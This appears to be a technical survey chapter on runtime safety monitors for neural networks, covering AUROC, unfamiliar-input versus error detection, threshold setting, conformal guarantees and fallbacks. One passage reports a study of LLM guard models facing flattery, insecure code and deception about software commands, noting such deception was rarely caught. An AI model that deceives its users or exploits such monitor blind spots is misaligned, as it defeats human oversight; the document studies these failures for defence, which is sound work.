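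Some studies report detection at a fixed false-alarm rate instead. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because most real prompts are harmless and a safeguard that blocks too many of them becomes unusable. This measure is closer to the trade-off, but it still doesn't account for how rare errors are. If the example monitor ran beside a better network that gets only 5 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and still caught 80% of errors and rejected 8.4% of right answers, it would catch four errors and raise 84 false alarms. That is 21 false alarms per error caught, up from two. Its AUROC and its detection at a fixed false-alarm rate would stay the same, while its safety gain would fall from 0.04 to 0.004.

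Before anyone chooses a threshold, the AUROC is still useful for checking whether a score contains any information. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of networks trained by reinforcement learning, uses it as the main measure of how well a score separates normal from abnormal situations. It separately reports false alarms at the chosen threshold and the delay before an alarm, because a monitor can rank situations well and still warn too late.

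Even as a measure of ranking, the AUROC depends on the mix of inputs in the test. Suppose a monitor scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 2 on easy questions, but 5 and 6 on hard ones. Its AUROC is a perfect 1 within each group but falls to 0.75 in an equal mixture of the two, because right answers to hard questions score higher than wrong answers to easy ones. A second monitor that reaches only 0.8 within each group, but uses the same scale for both, would have a higher AUROC on the mixture.

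Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, looked for such reversals in real results. They compared pairs of confidence scores for an image classifier on damaged photographs. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the same score won in all four broad families of damage, and on separate test images it kept its lead in every possible mixture of the families. When they split the damage into 15 types, 14 comparisons had a consistent winner. Ten of these winners kept their lead in every mixture, one fell behind by at least 0.05 in some mixture, and the other three remained undecided.

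Reversals were more common among 35 scores for a language model's answers to four kinds of task. In 66 of the 595 possible pairs, one score beat the other on every task but did worse on some mixture of the tasks. Rescaling each score to have the same distribution on every task removed all 66 reversals, but this is possible in operation only if each input's task is known.

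## Should the alarm catch unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

Researchers disagree about what a learned monitor is for. Some want it to reject unfamiliar (OOD) inputs, and others want it to reject inputs that the network gets wrong (OMS). The two goals conflict in two of the four possible cases:

| Input | Network's answer | Alarm if the goal is unfamiliar inputs | Alarm if the goal is wrong answers |
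|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | No | No |
| Familiar | Wrong | No | Yes |
| Unfamiliar | Right | Yes | No |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | Yes | Yes |

Current work still mixes the terms. In *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction*, Sanad, Sikal and colleagues (2026) study a network that predicts how fast a processor will run a program. They label a test input OOD if the network's error on it is among the largest 1%, so every OOD input is by definition one on which the network predicts badly.

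### The case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers know a network's error rate only for inputs like the ones they tested. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car built for Europe. The developers' safety argument covers only the operational design domain (ODD), so they have no evidence that the network's answer is right. On this view, an alarm is justified even if the network reads the sign correctly.

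This approach also needs no examples of failure. A monitor trained on known failures may miss a kind nobody has thought of, but a monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs might still flag the input. Dario and colleagues note that aviation guidance also calls for this kind of monitoring.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on language models in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on deliberately narrow data, then tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from that data, such as extreme flattery and lying about failed software commands. At a threshold that rejected 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model caught an average of 38.8% of unsafe conversations. Adding two measures of unfamiliarity, the Mahalanobis distance and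 perplexity (how badly a language model predicts the text), raised this to 45.7%. In a separate comparison, the best combination built on a small model did at least as well as a guard model 20 times larger.

The gain was uneven, and no method caught even 20% of the conversations with insecure code or with deception about software commands. The guard model alone rejected none of the harmless conversations that the researchers had translated into Swahili, but with the Mahalanobis distance it rejected 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to calculate the distance cut this to 7.6% without lowering the share of unsafe conversations caught.

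Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms. But the experiment covers only one language, and developers must first notice the alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless. Until they do, speakers of the next unfamiliar language will get almost no use out of the system. Using perplexity alone may be a better trade-off, since it raised the catch rate to 43.1% and rejected 10.9% of the Swahili conversations.

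### The case for rejecting wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's job is to stop errors, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for them. Unfamiliarity is also poorly defined, because nobody can say where familiar inputs end. They cite Balestriero and colleagues, who found that even ordinary test images almost always lie outside the region that the training images span. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, gives this ambiguity as its reason for testing monitors on errors rather than on unfamiliar inputs.

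Brightness shows the problem. In one of Guérin and colleagues' examples, a network labels 93.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. At brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4, the figure falls to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Suppose a system receives 1,000 ordinary photographs and 1,000 brightened ones, and a perfect OOD monitor rejects exactly the brightened ones. These accuracies give the following results:

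| Brightness factor | Errors caught | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 196 | 63 | 804 |
| 3 | 448 | 63 | 552 |
| 4 | 621 | 63 | 379 |

The monitor makes no mistakes at its own task, but it always misses the 63 errors on ordinary photographs. At a factor of 2, about four in five alarms are false.

Guérin and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a larger scale. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine unfamiliar ones: three with new classes, three with altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and three with deliberate attacks on the network. Testing each pair with two network designs gave 54 scenarios. They knew which images came from which collection, so they could simulate a perfect OOD monitor.

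When the unfamiliar inputs came from new classes, every alarm was correct, because the network cannot correctly label a class it never learned. But the perfect monitor still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of these scenarios. It missed more with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% figure is probably optimistic for ordinary use, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose only 1% of inputs belong to new classes, and the network gets 6.3% of the familiar ones wrong. Among 10,000 inputs, the network would make 100 errors on new classes and about 624 on familiar ones, so a perfect OOD monitor would catch only 14% of the errors.

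The goal also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors in all 54 scenarios, first on detecting unfamiliar images and then on detecting errors. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such clear lead on unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by how well it detects unfamiliar images could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

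The goal also affects how developers should build a monitor. An image that the network got wrong in training is familiar, but it is a bad example of an input the network can handle. Leaving such images out when building a simple box monitor slightly raised the average share of errors it caught, from 75% to 77%, with almost no downside. The share of alarms raised on actual errors stayed at about 68%.

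### Monitors trained on a detector's failures

Stronger evidence for targeting errors comes from a monitor trained on them. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied an object detector that looked for people in photographs, and counted a photograph as a failure if the detector missed anyone. They trained the monitor on tens of thousands of photographs labelled this way. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and raises the alarm when the two do not match.

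On 2,693 ordinary photographs, the trained monitor separated the detector's failures from its successes with an AUROC of 0.929. Three monitors that checked for unusual features in the detector scored between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than guessing. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. Each monitor's threshold was meant to give false alarms on 5% of the images the detector handled correctly. At these thresholds, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the trained monitor accepted, but at most 65.5% in those that the three unfamiliarity monitors accepted.

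The comparison favours the trained monitor because the other three had no examples of failure. Labels do not explain the whole gap, since a simpler monitor that used the same labels but took only DINO's features as input reached 69.1%. The trained monitor may also partly have learned to recognise crowds, because an image with many people offers more chances to miss one.

The gap narrowed on unfamiliar images such as cartoons, paintings and scenes in bad weather, where the trained monitor's AUROC fell to 0.803, against 0.689 for the best unfamiliarity monitor. On sketches, one unfamiliarity monitor was better than the trained monitor at choosing images in which the detector had found the people. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that unfamiliarity and failure tend to occur together in such extreme styles. This is not so on ordinary photographs, where looking for unfamiliar features was almost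 useless.

### Can a monitor recognise unfamiliar inputs at all?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many OOD monitors do not measure unfamiliarity. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily.

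Confidence has a different flaw, which is that a network may be unsure about a familiar photograph because it contains two objects and either label would fit. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to distinguish such photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

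For a monitor meant to catch errors, this second flaw is partly a strength. A photograph with two plausible labels is familiar, but the network may well choose the label counted as wrong. This helps explain why softmax confidence ranked errors better than feature distance did in earlier comparisons, although distance was better at detecting very different images.

Training a network to detect unfamiliar inputs can also make it less accurate. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, in which developers train the network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images. This improved detection of most new classes, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images from classes the network was trained to recognize. They recommend that developers first decide whether the network should handle a change or reject it.

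Detecting unfamiliar inputs also has mathematical limits. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a learner that sees only familiar examples can learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm, given enough examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best available rule for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs within a stated range.

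Consider a rule h that only accepts or rejects inputs. Let R_in(h) be the share of familiar inputs that it rejects, R_out(h) the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts, and α the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar. The total error is

R(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

Fang and colleagues prove that learning is possible only if the following holds for every α:

min R(h) = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h)

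A monitor that never raises an alarm has R_in = 0, and one that always raises an alarm has R_out = 0, so the right-hand side is 0. The left-hand side can be 0 only if a single monitor accepts all familiar inputs and rejects all unfamiliar ones, which is impossible if some inputs could be either.

Suppose dim images make up 20% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and the monitor cannot distinguish familiar dim images from unfamiliar ones. If 10% of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting dim images causes mistakes on 6% of inputs and rejecting them causes mistakes on 18%, so the monitor should accept them. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting dim images causes mistakes on 30% of inputs and rejecting them causes mistakes on 10%, so the monitor should reject them. The familiar training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can use them to determine which rule is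 better.

Learning can fail even without overlap, because a finite set of examples leaves gaps where unfamiliar inputs may lie. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a stronger version of this. They also show that learning is possible if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The monitor then accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example.

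This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input. With few examples, it rejects almost everything, but false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. Nobody knows τ for camera images, and filling the familiar region could take an enormous number of examples. Fang and colleagues expect learning to work when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style, but perhaps not when they resemble them. They conclude that no single method will work everywhere.

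The advantage of targeting errors is limited to familiar inputs, for which developers can collect the network's mistakes and measure how many the monitor catches. These theorems do not make errors on unfamiliar inputs easier to predict, because a learner with only familiar examples cannot predict which unfamiliar inputs the network will get wrong either.

### Three monitors on the runway detector

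The two goals can be combined. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) suggests a definition that covers both: inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". These include inputs the network would get wrong and inputs for which the developers would rather not rely on it.

Three of the four researchers who had argued that OOD detection is not enough later worked on the runway study by Dario and colleagues, which combines both kinds of monitor. The study classifies a monitor as OOD if it uses only the input, and as OMS if it uses the network's internal values or output. By this definition, most published "OOD detectors" are OMS monitors.

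The study ran the three monitors in series. The ODD and OOD monitors screened each image before the network processed it, and the OMS monitor, a box monitor, checked the network's internal values afterwards.

The 2,212 test images showed 79 runways that did not appear in training, and an answer counted as correct only if the network's box closely matched the true outline of the runway. The last column of the table, which is not from the study, gives the safety gain from the same number of random alarms. It is the network's error rate of 20.2% multiplied by the share of images rejected.

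| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

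Together, the three monitors removed about half of the hazard but did only slightly better than chance. The OMS monitor alone gained nearly twice as much as chance. The OOD monitor beat chance by about five images out of 2,212, which could easily be luck.

Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains (0.097 compared with 0.127, or 76%). This is weak evidence, because three independent random monitors with the same rejection rates would reach about 85% of their sum.

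It is more informative to look at what each monitor adds to the other two. Per 1,000 images, adding the OOD monitor brings 131 more alarms, 23 of them on errors. Random alarms on the remaining images would also have caught about 23. Adding the OMS monitor brings only 59 more alarms and again catches 23 errors, where random alarms would have caught about 12. On these images, the OMS monitor did most of the useful work. (The ODD monitor has a separate purpose, since it should reject images outside the landing conditions even when the network gets them right.)

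The case for including an OOD monitor rests more on damaged images. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of damage at three strengths. These are the results at the highest strength:

| Damage | Original hazard | OOD gain | OOD cost | OMS gain | OMS cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
| Defocus blur | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.384 | 0.130 | 0.154 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |
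| Fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 0.407 | 0.284 | 0.433 | 0.083 | 0.104 |

In the first three rows, the OOD monitor raised an alarm on every image, since its gain and cost add up to 1. Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on four images out of five, so always raising an alarm is sensible if the fallback is safe.

In heavy fog, the network was right on 71% of the images, but the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejected about 95% of all the fog images. Whether that is too many depends on whether the monitor is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers. The detector's operational design domain (ODD) excludes fog, but the ODD monitor had no weather data and could not enforce that condition. The OOD monitor enforced it instead, and the availability cost metric counts its alarms as false whenever the network's answer was right.

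The OMS monitor did worse than random alarms on heavily noisy images. Per 1,000 such images, it raised 132 alarms and caught 47 of the 816 errors, while the same number of random alarms would have caught about 108. Noise that disturbs the network also disturbs the internal values this monitor depends on.

Dario and colleagues recommend rejecting clearly abnormal images first and leaving the finer decisions to the OMS monitor. They accept a high rejection rate for damaged images because they expect such damage to be rare. That reason does not justify the false alarms on the ordinary test set, where the three monitors together rejected 39% of the images that the network handled correctly. The researchers consider availability too low for safety-critical use.

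## Choosing how sensitive the alarm should be

Moving a learned monitor's threshold τ trades missed errors against false alarms, and the right balance depends on what each mistake costs.

### Chow's rule

Suppose the network's answer to an input x is wrong with probability p(x). Using the answer costs p(x) × C_error on average, where C_error is the cost of an error. Rejecting it costs C_reject whether the answer was right or wrong. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

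p(x) > C_reject / C_error

Engineers call this Chow's rule, after Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If rejecting an input has a loss of 1 and an error has a loss of 100, the monitor should raise the alarm whenever the probability of error exceeds 1%. At exactly 1%, either choice gives the same expected loss, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes.

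If lost work has no value and the fallback does no harm, C_reject is zero and the limit falls to zero. The monitor should then reject every input that has any chance of error, which for a real network means practically all of them. At the other extreme, if rejecting an input is as bad as an error, the monitor should never raise an alarm. C_reject has to include any danger from the fallback, such as a parachute carrying a drone onto a road.

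The rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above or below the limit. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes, in which rejecting an input is treated as 0.2 times as bad as an error. The system should then answer if one class has a probability above 80%, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

A wrong estimate matters if it puts an input on the wrong side of the rejection threshold. Suppose an overconfident network reports a 0.5% chance of error for a group of inputs but gets 5% of them wrong. If each rejection counts as a loss of 1 and each error as a loss of 100, the rule accepts these answers at an average loss of 5, although rejecting them would give a loss of only 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors,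 and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

The costs can be just as hard to estimate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of assigning a cost to disengaging an autopilot. They prefer to let developers choose an acceptable error rate and then have the network answer as many inputs as possible within it.

### Coverage and selective risk

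*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines the two quantities used in this approach. Coverage is the share of inputs that the monitor accepts. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs, which is their error rate if all errors count equally. In the example of 1,000 inputs and 120 alarms, coverage was 88% and selective risk was 1.1%.

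The table below lists ten invented inputs, sorted by warning score. Each row shows what happens if developers set τ at that row's score, so that the monitor accepts that input and every input above it.

| Score | Network's answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.05 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.08 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.10 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.15 | wrong | 50% | 20% |
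| 0.20 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.30 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.45 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk, but it can also raise it. Moving τ from 0.30 to 0.15 rejects two more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the error rate among the accepted answers rises from 14% to 20%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a learner can guarantee zero risk without rejecting every input. Their method keeps every candidate rule that fits all the training examples and accepts a new input only if all these rules give the same answer. If the labels contain no mistakes and the true rule is among the candidates, an accepted answer is never wrong. With a finite number of candidates, the guaranteed limit on the share of rejected inputs shrinks roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many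 candidates, this limit can fail. Even for rules that separate two classes with a straight line, some distributions of inputs force every zero-risk learner to reject everything.

Guerin and colleagues object that coverage and selective risk don't measure the harm a wrong rejection can do. The two measures are most useful when the fallback is safe and has about the same consequences each time.

### Rare failures

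A threshold that works well on a test full of errors can produce mostly false alarms in use. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of errors and rejects 5% of right answers. The table shows what happens over 10,000 inputs:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

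For half of the alarms to be right in the last row, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

A monitor can still be worth having when 98% of its alarms are false. If an alarm costs 1 and an error costs 100, the ten errors in the last row would cost 1,000 without a monitor. With the monitor, the one missed error costs 100 and the 509 alarms cost 509, for a total of 609. If only one answer in 10,000 were wrong, the monitor would raise the average cost per 10,000 answers from 100 to about 511. The alarms lower the total cost as long as the fraction of them that are correct exceeds C_reject / C_error, which is Chow's rule applied to all the alarms together.

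### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

An error rate measured on a small test may be low by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, allows for this. Developers choose a target error rate r and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. They then proceed as follows:

1. Collect m labelled inputs that the network did not train on, and sort them by warning score.
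2. Try the threshold in the middle of the list. Count the accepted inputs, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Calculate b, the highest true error rate that is still plausible after seeing only k errors.
4. If b is below r, try a looser threshold halfway through the remaining part of the list. Otherwise, try a stricter one.
5. Repeat until the search has narrowed to one threshold, which takes about log₂ m steps.

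The bound b is the solution of

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / (number of steps)

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of n. The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. Dividing δ by the number of steps compensates for trying several thresholds, since any of them might look good by luck.

With 5,000 labelled inputs, the search takes 13 steps. If δ is 0.1% and the network makes no errors on 1,000 accepted inputs, b is 0.94%. If the monitor accepts all 5,000 and the network makes no errors, b is still 0.19%. Developers with this many inputs therefore cannot guarantee an error rate of 0.1% at this confidence unless the monitor rejects everything.

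Geifman and El-Yaniv used softmax confidence as the score and set δ to 0.1%. The table gives the share of fresh test images that the monitor accepted at each target (a dash means that they reported no result):

| Target error rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | – | – |
| 2% | 85% | 21% | 26% |
| 5% | 96% | 45% | 49% |
| 10% | – | 60% | 65% |
| 20% | – | 78% | 87% |

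The CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 65 of every 1,000 images. With a target error rate of 1% among accepted images, the monitor caught roughly 57 of those 65 errors and raised about 157 false alarms. On ImageNet, getting the error rate down to 2% meant rejecting three quarters of the images. These networks date from 2017, and a more accurate network would need fewer rejections.

Error rates on the fresh images stayed below every target in the table, but the published bounds look tighter than the formula allows. At the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the network made about 31 errors on 3,911 accepted tuning images. For those counts, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the paper reports 0.99%. The figures therefore do not support the stated 99.9% confidence.

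### Conformal calibration

The main concern with a warning system is often the share of dangers it misses, and measuring that share precisely requires many examples of danger. A monitor that misses 5% of dangers has about a 21% chance of catching all 30 in a test set of 30, so a perfect score on such a test is only weak evidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5%.

Conformal calibration gives a different kind of guarantee, based on ranks, that needs far fewer examples. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, use it to limit missed errors:

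1. Collect M situations that turned out to be dangerous, and compute the warning score for each from the information available beforehand.
2. Compute the score of a new situation and compare it with the M stored scores.
3. Stay silent only if the new situation looks safer than roughly a share 1 − ε of the dangerous examples. Otherwise, raise the alarm.

Suppose M is 39 and ε is 5%. The monitor then stays silent only if the new situation looks safer than at least 38 of the 39 examples. If the new situation is in fact dangerous and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the ranking. Only two of those places lead to silence, so the chance of a missed danger is 2/40, or 5%. The numbers do not always divide so neatly, and the general bound is

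probability of missing a danger ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1)

The last term is large when dangerous examples are scarce. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% with this bound, developers need at least 20 dangerous examples, and with fewer the algorithm always raises the alarm. Luo and colleagues find that about 30 are enough in practice. They also prove that if a monitor uses only the ranking and must miss at most a share ε of dangers, its false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (M + 1)ε. With nine dangerous examples (M = 9) and a 1% limit on misses, it raises the alarm in at least 90% of safe situations.

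The guarantee holds for any score, but an uninformative score can keep missed errors low only by raising so many false alarms that the system is rarely available. Luo and colleagues tested the method on a robot gripper, using a network's estimate of whether each grasp would succeed as the score. With ε at 5%, the monitor missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of good ones. With ε at 10%, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the monitor still met its limit on missed failures but raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of good grasps.

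They also tested a driver-warning system on recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore. With only 50 to 70 dangerous examples, the system kept the rate of missed dangers within the bound and the false alarm rate generally well below 1%. However, a situation counted as dangerous if another road user came within a set distance, weighted by direction, whether or not a crash followed.

The 5% in such a guarantee is an average over everything that can vary, including the choice of calibration examples. An unlucky set of examples can produce a monitor that misses more than 5% of dangers. The average can also hide poor performance in particular conditions. If one danger in ten occurs in rain and the rest on dry roads, a monitor that misses 20% of dangers in rain and 3.3% on dry roads still meets a 5% target. Luo and colleagues add that one missed danger may make others more likely, which matters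 more to a company with a large fleet than to a single driver.

Developers can instead limit false alarms by applying the same method to successful examples. *ReAP* (2026), a monitor for robots, uses successful runs to set thresholds that can change during a task, because normal scores differ between phases of the task.

### When the future differs from the calibration data

Both guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the calibration set. Geifman and El-Yaniv require all inputs to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Luo and colleagues require only that each new dangerous situation be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the combined list is equally likely. Their limit on missed dangers still holds if danger becomes more or less frequent, because the calculation uses only dangerous examples, but it no longer holds if a new kind of danger looks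 safer than the old ones.

This assumption often fails in practice. For example, the jailbreak detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested rejected far more of real users' harmless prompts than intended. *RESCUE* (2026), an evaluation of robot monitors, therefore calculates costs using the false-alarm rate measured on separate runs rather than the nominal target.

Dang and colleagues studied this problem in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, which asks how to choose a threshold without knowing what will go wrong. Like Guérin and colleagues, they paired three image collections and two network designs with nine threats: new classes, image damage and deliberate attacks. With four scores (softmax, energy, Mahalanobis distance and boxes), this gave 216 combinations. For each one, they set the threshold with four kinds of tuning data:

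| Tuning data | What developers know in advance |
|---|---|
| Familiar images only | Nothing about possible threats |
| Familiar images and the target threat | The threat the monitor will face |
| Familiar images and the eight other threats | Some threats, but not the one it will face |
| Familiar images and all nine threats | The right threat among many others |

The test set always contained new familiar images and new examples of the target threat.

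The researchers first chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the tuning data. In 116 of 864 runs, this produced a monitor that rejected every test input. F1 penalises the always-alarm monitor only when errors are rare. If 80% of the tuning images are errors, always raising the alarm gives an F1 of 0.89. They therefore tried two alternatives. One was to repeat examples of the rarer kind until right and wrong answers were roughly balanced, and then use F1. The other was the g-mean:

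g-mean = √(share of errors caught × share of right answers accepted)

The g-mean is zero both for a monitor that always raises an alarm and for one that never does. In the tests, setting the sensitivity by balanced F1 generally led to fewer missed errors, while setting it by the g-mean led to fewer false alarms.

Tuning on the target threat worked best, as expected. Adding the other eight threats made the results worse, and with those threats included, it made no significant difference whether the target threat was included too. Dang and colleagues explain that the other threats diluted its effect. For developers who do not know the threat, they recommend tuning on familiar images alone, using the g-mean. This also balanced false alarms and missed errors better than the usual threshold, which lets 95% of right answers pass. The usual threshold raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

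One case shows how much the tuning data can matter. The monitor uses Mahalanobis distance, and the target threat is an attack that makes small changes to the pixels. All six thresholds in the table apply to the same score, with an AUROC of 0.848:

| Tuning data | Balanced F1: errors caught | Balanced F1: right answers rejected | g-mean: errors caught | g-mean: right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
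| Familiar only | 97% | 45% | 91% | 32% |
| Familiar and target threat | 91% | 32% | 88% | 29% |
| Familiar and other threats | 94% | 35% | 61% | 16% |

The researchers chose this case because the tuning data made an unusually large difference, so the typical loss from not knowing the threat may be smaller. Their statistical tests across all 216 combinations show which approach ranks higher, but not by how much. The researchers suggest that a narrower set of related threats might work better than the broad mixture.

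### Thresholds that adapt in operation

If conditions change, a monitor can keep adjusting its threshold. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proved that a simple adjustment of this kind achieves the intended rate in the long run, whatever the data. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, examines a version that updates the threshold directly after every input:

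new τ = τ + η(e − α)

Here e is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each step without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. Nine steps without an alarm therefore cancel the increase from one alarm, which keeps the alarm rate near 10%.

The rate stays near 10% even if the network begins to fail, because the rule doesn't take into account whether alarms were right. Atarmla proves that a fault that suddenly and permanently raises every score by 2, where 1 is the standard deviation of normal scores, causes 2/0.05 = 40 extra alarms in total. By then the threshold has also risen by 2, and the alarm rate returns to 10% although the fault is still there. A slow fault is even harder to notice. If it raises the scores by 0.0005 per step, the alarm rate settles at 11% and is still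 there after 16,000 steps, when the scores have risen by 8.

Atarmla also proves a limit for every monitor. If a monitor must tolerate harmless drift at speeds up to v in either direction, it cannot reliably detect a fault that moves at speeds up to 2v. A fault that rises at 2v during a harmless fall at v produces the same scores as a harmless rise at v, so no monitor can raise the alarm more often in one case than in the other.

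A monitor can avoid part of this problem if it receives feedback on outcomes. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for robot arms that is told after each attempt whether the robot succeeded. An alarm can be false only if the attempt succeeds, so the threshold is adjusted only after successes. In simulation, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the actual rate was 8.2% to 8.9% across the test suites. It rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together.

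Updating the threshold after every attempt instead reduced false alarms to 0.5%, but it also reduced the share of failures the monitor flagged from 94% to 29%, because correct alarms on failures raised the threshold as if they were false alarms.

Because no threshold can correct a bad ranking, Jadhav and colleagues also refit the last layer of the monitor's network. This raised the average AUROC from 0.536 to 0.656 on recorded runs of real robots after a change of task or robot software. Those runs included too few calibration examples to test a 10% false-alarm target. The method also needs a monitor that observes without intervening, because stopping the robot hides whether it would have succeeded. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) also combines an adaptive threshold with continued training, which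 keeps the monitor from becoming too cautious.

People can supply the missing information for monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), experts label every rejected input and a small random sample of the accepted ones. The sample is used to estimate how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor wrongly accepts, which the paper calls "false positives". If experts check 1% of accepted inputs, each unfamiliar one they find represents about 100. *ASAT* (2025) uses such feedback to update the score as well as the threshold, but its guarantee assumes correct labels and stable conditions.

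Some networks also keep learning in operation, which can change the scale of their uncertainty scores. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) finds that a fixed threshold is not enough for these networks. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) tests a monitor that adds up a classifier's recent errors and raises the alarm when the total passes a threshold. At a threshold of 8, the monitor detected larger changes reliably but raised far too many false alarms once the data contained noise. At 50, it detected fewer than 1% of changes, because the classifier adapted before enough errors had accumulated. A missed alarm does less harm if the classifier has already recovered, but the operators never learn that conditions have changed.

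## What the system does after an alarm

Even a correct alarm is of little use if the system has no safe fallback at that moment or too little time to complete it.

### Four kinds of fallback

Stopping is the simplest response to an alarm. A robot arm over a workbench can usually freeze where it is, so a false alarm causes only a short delay. The car in the emergency-braking example needs two and a half seconds to stop from 20 metres per second. It also has to stop somewhere safe, which rules out a railway crossing or the fast lane of a motorway. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop, because it needs forward speed to stay in the air.

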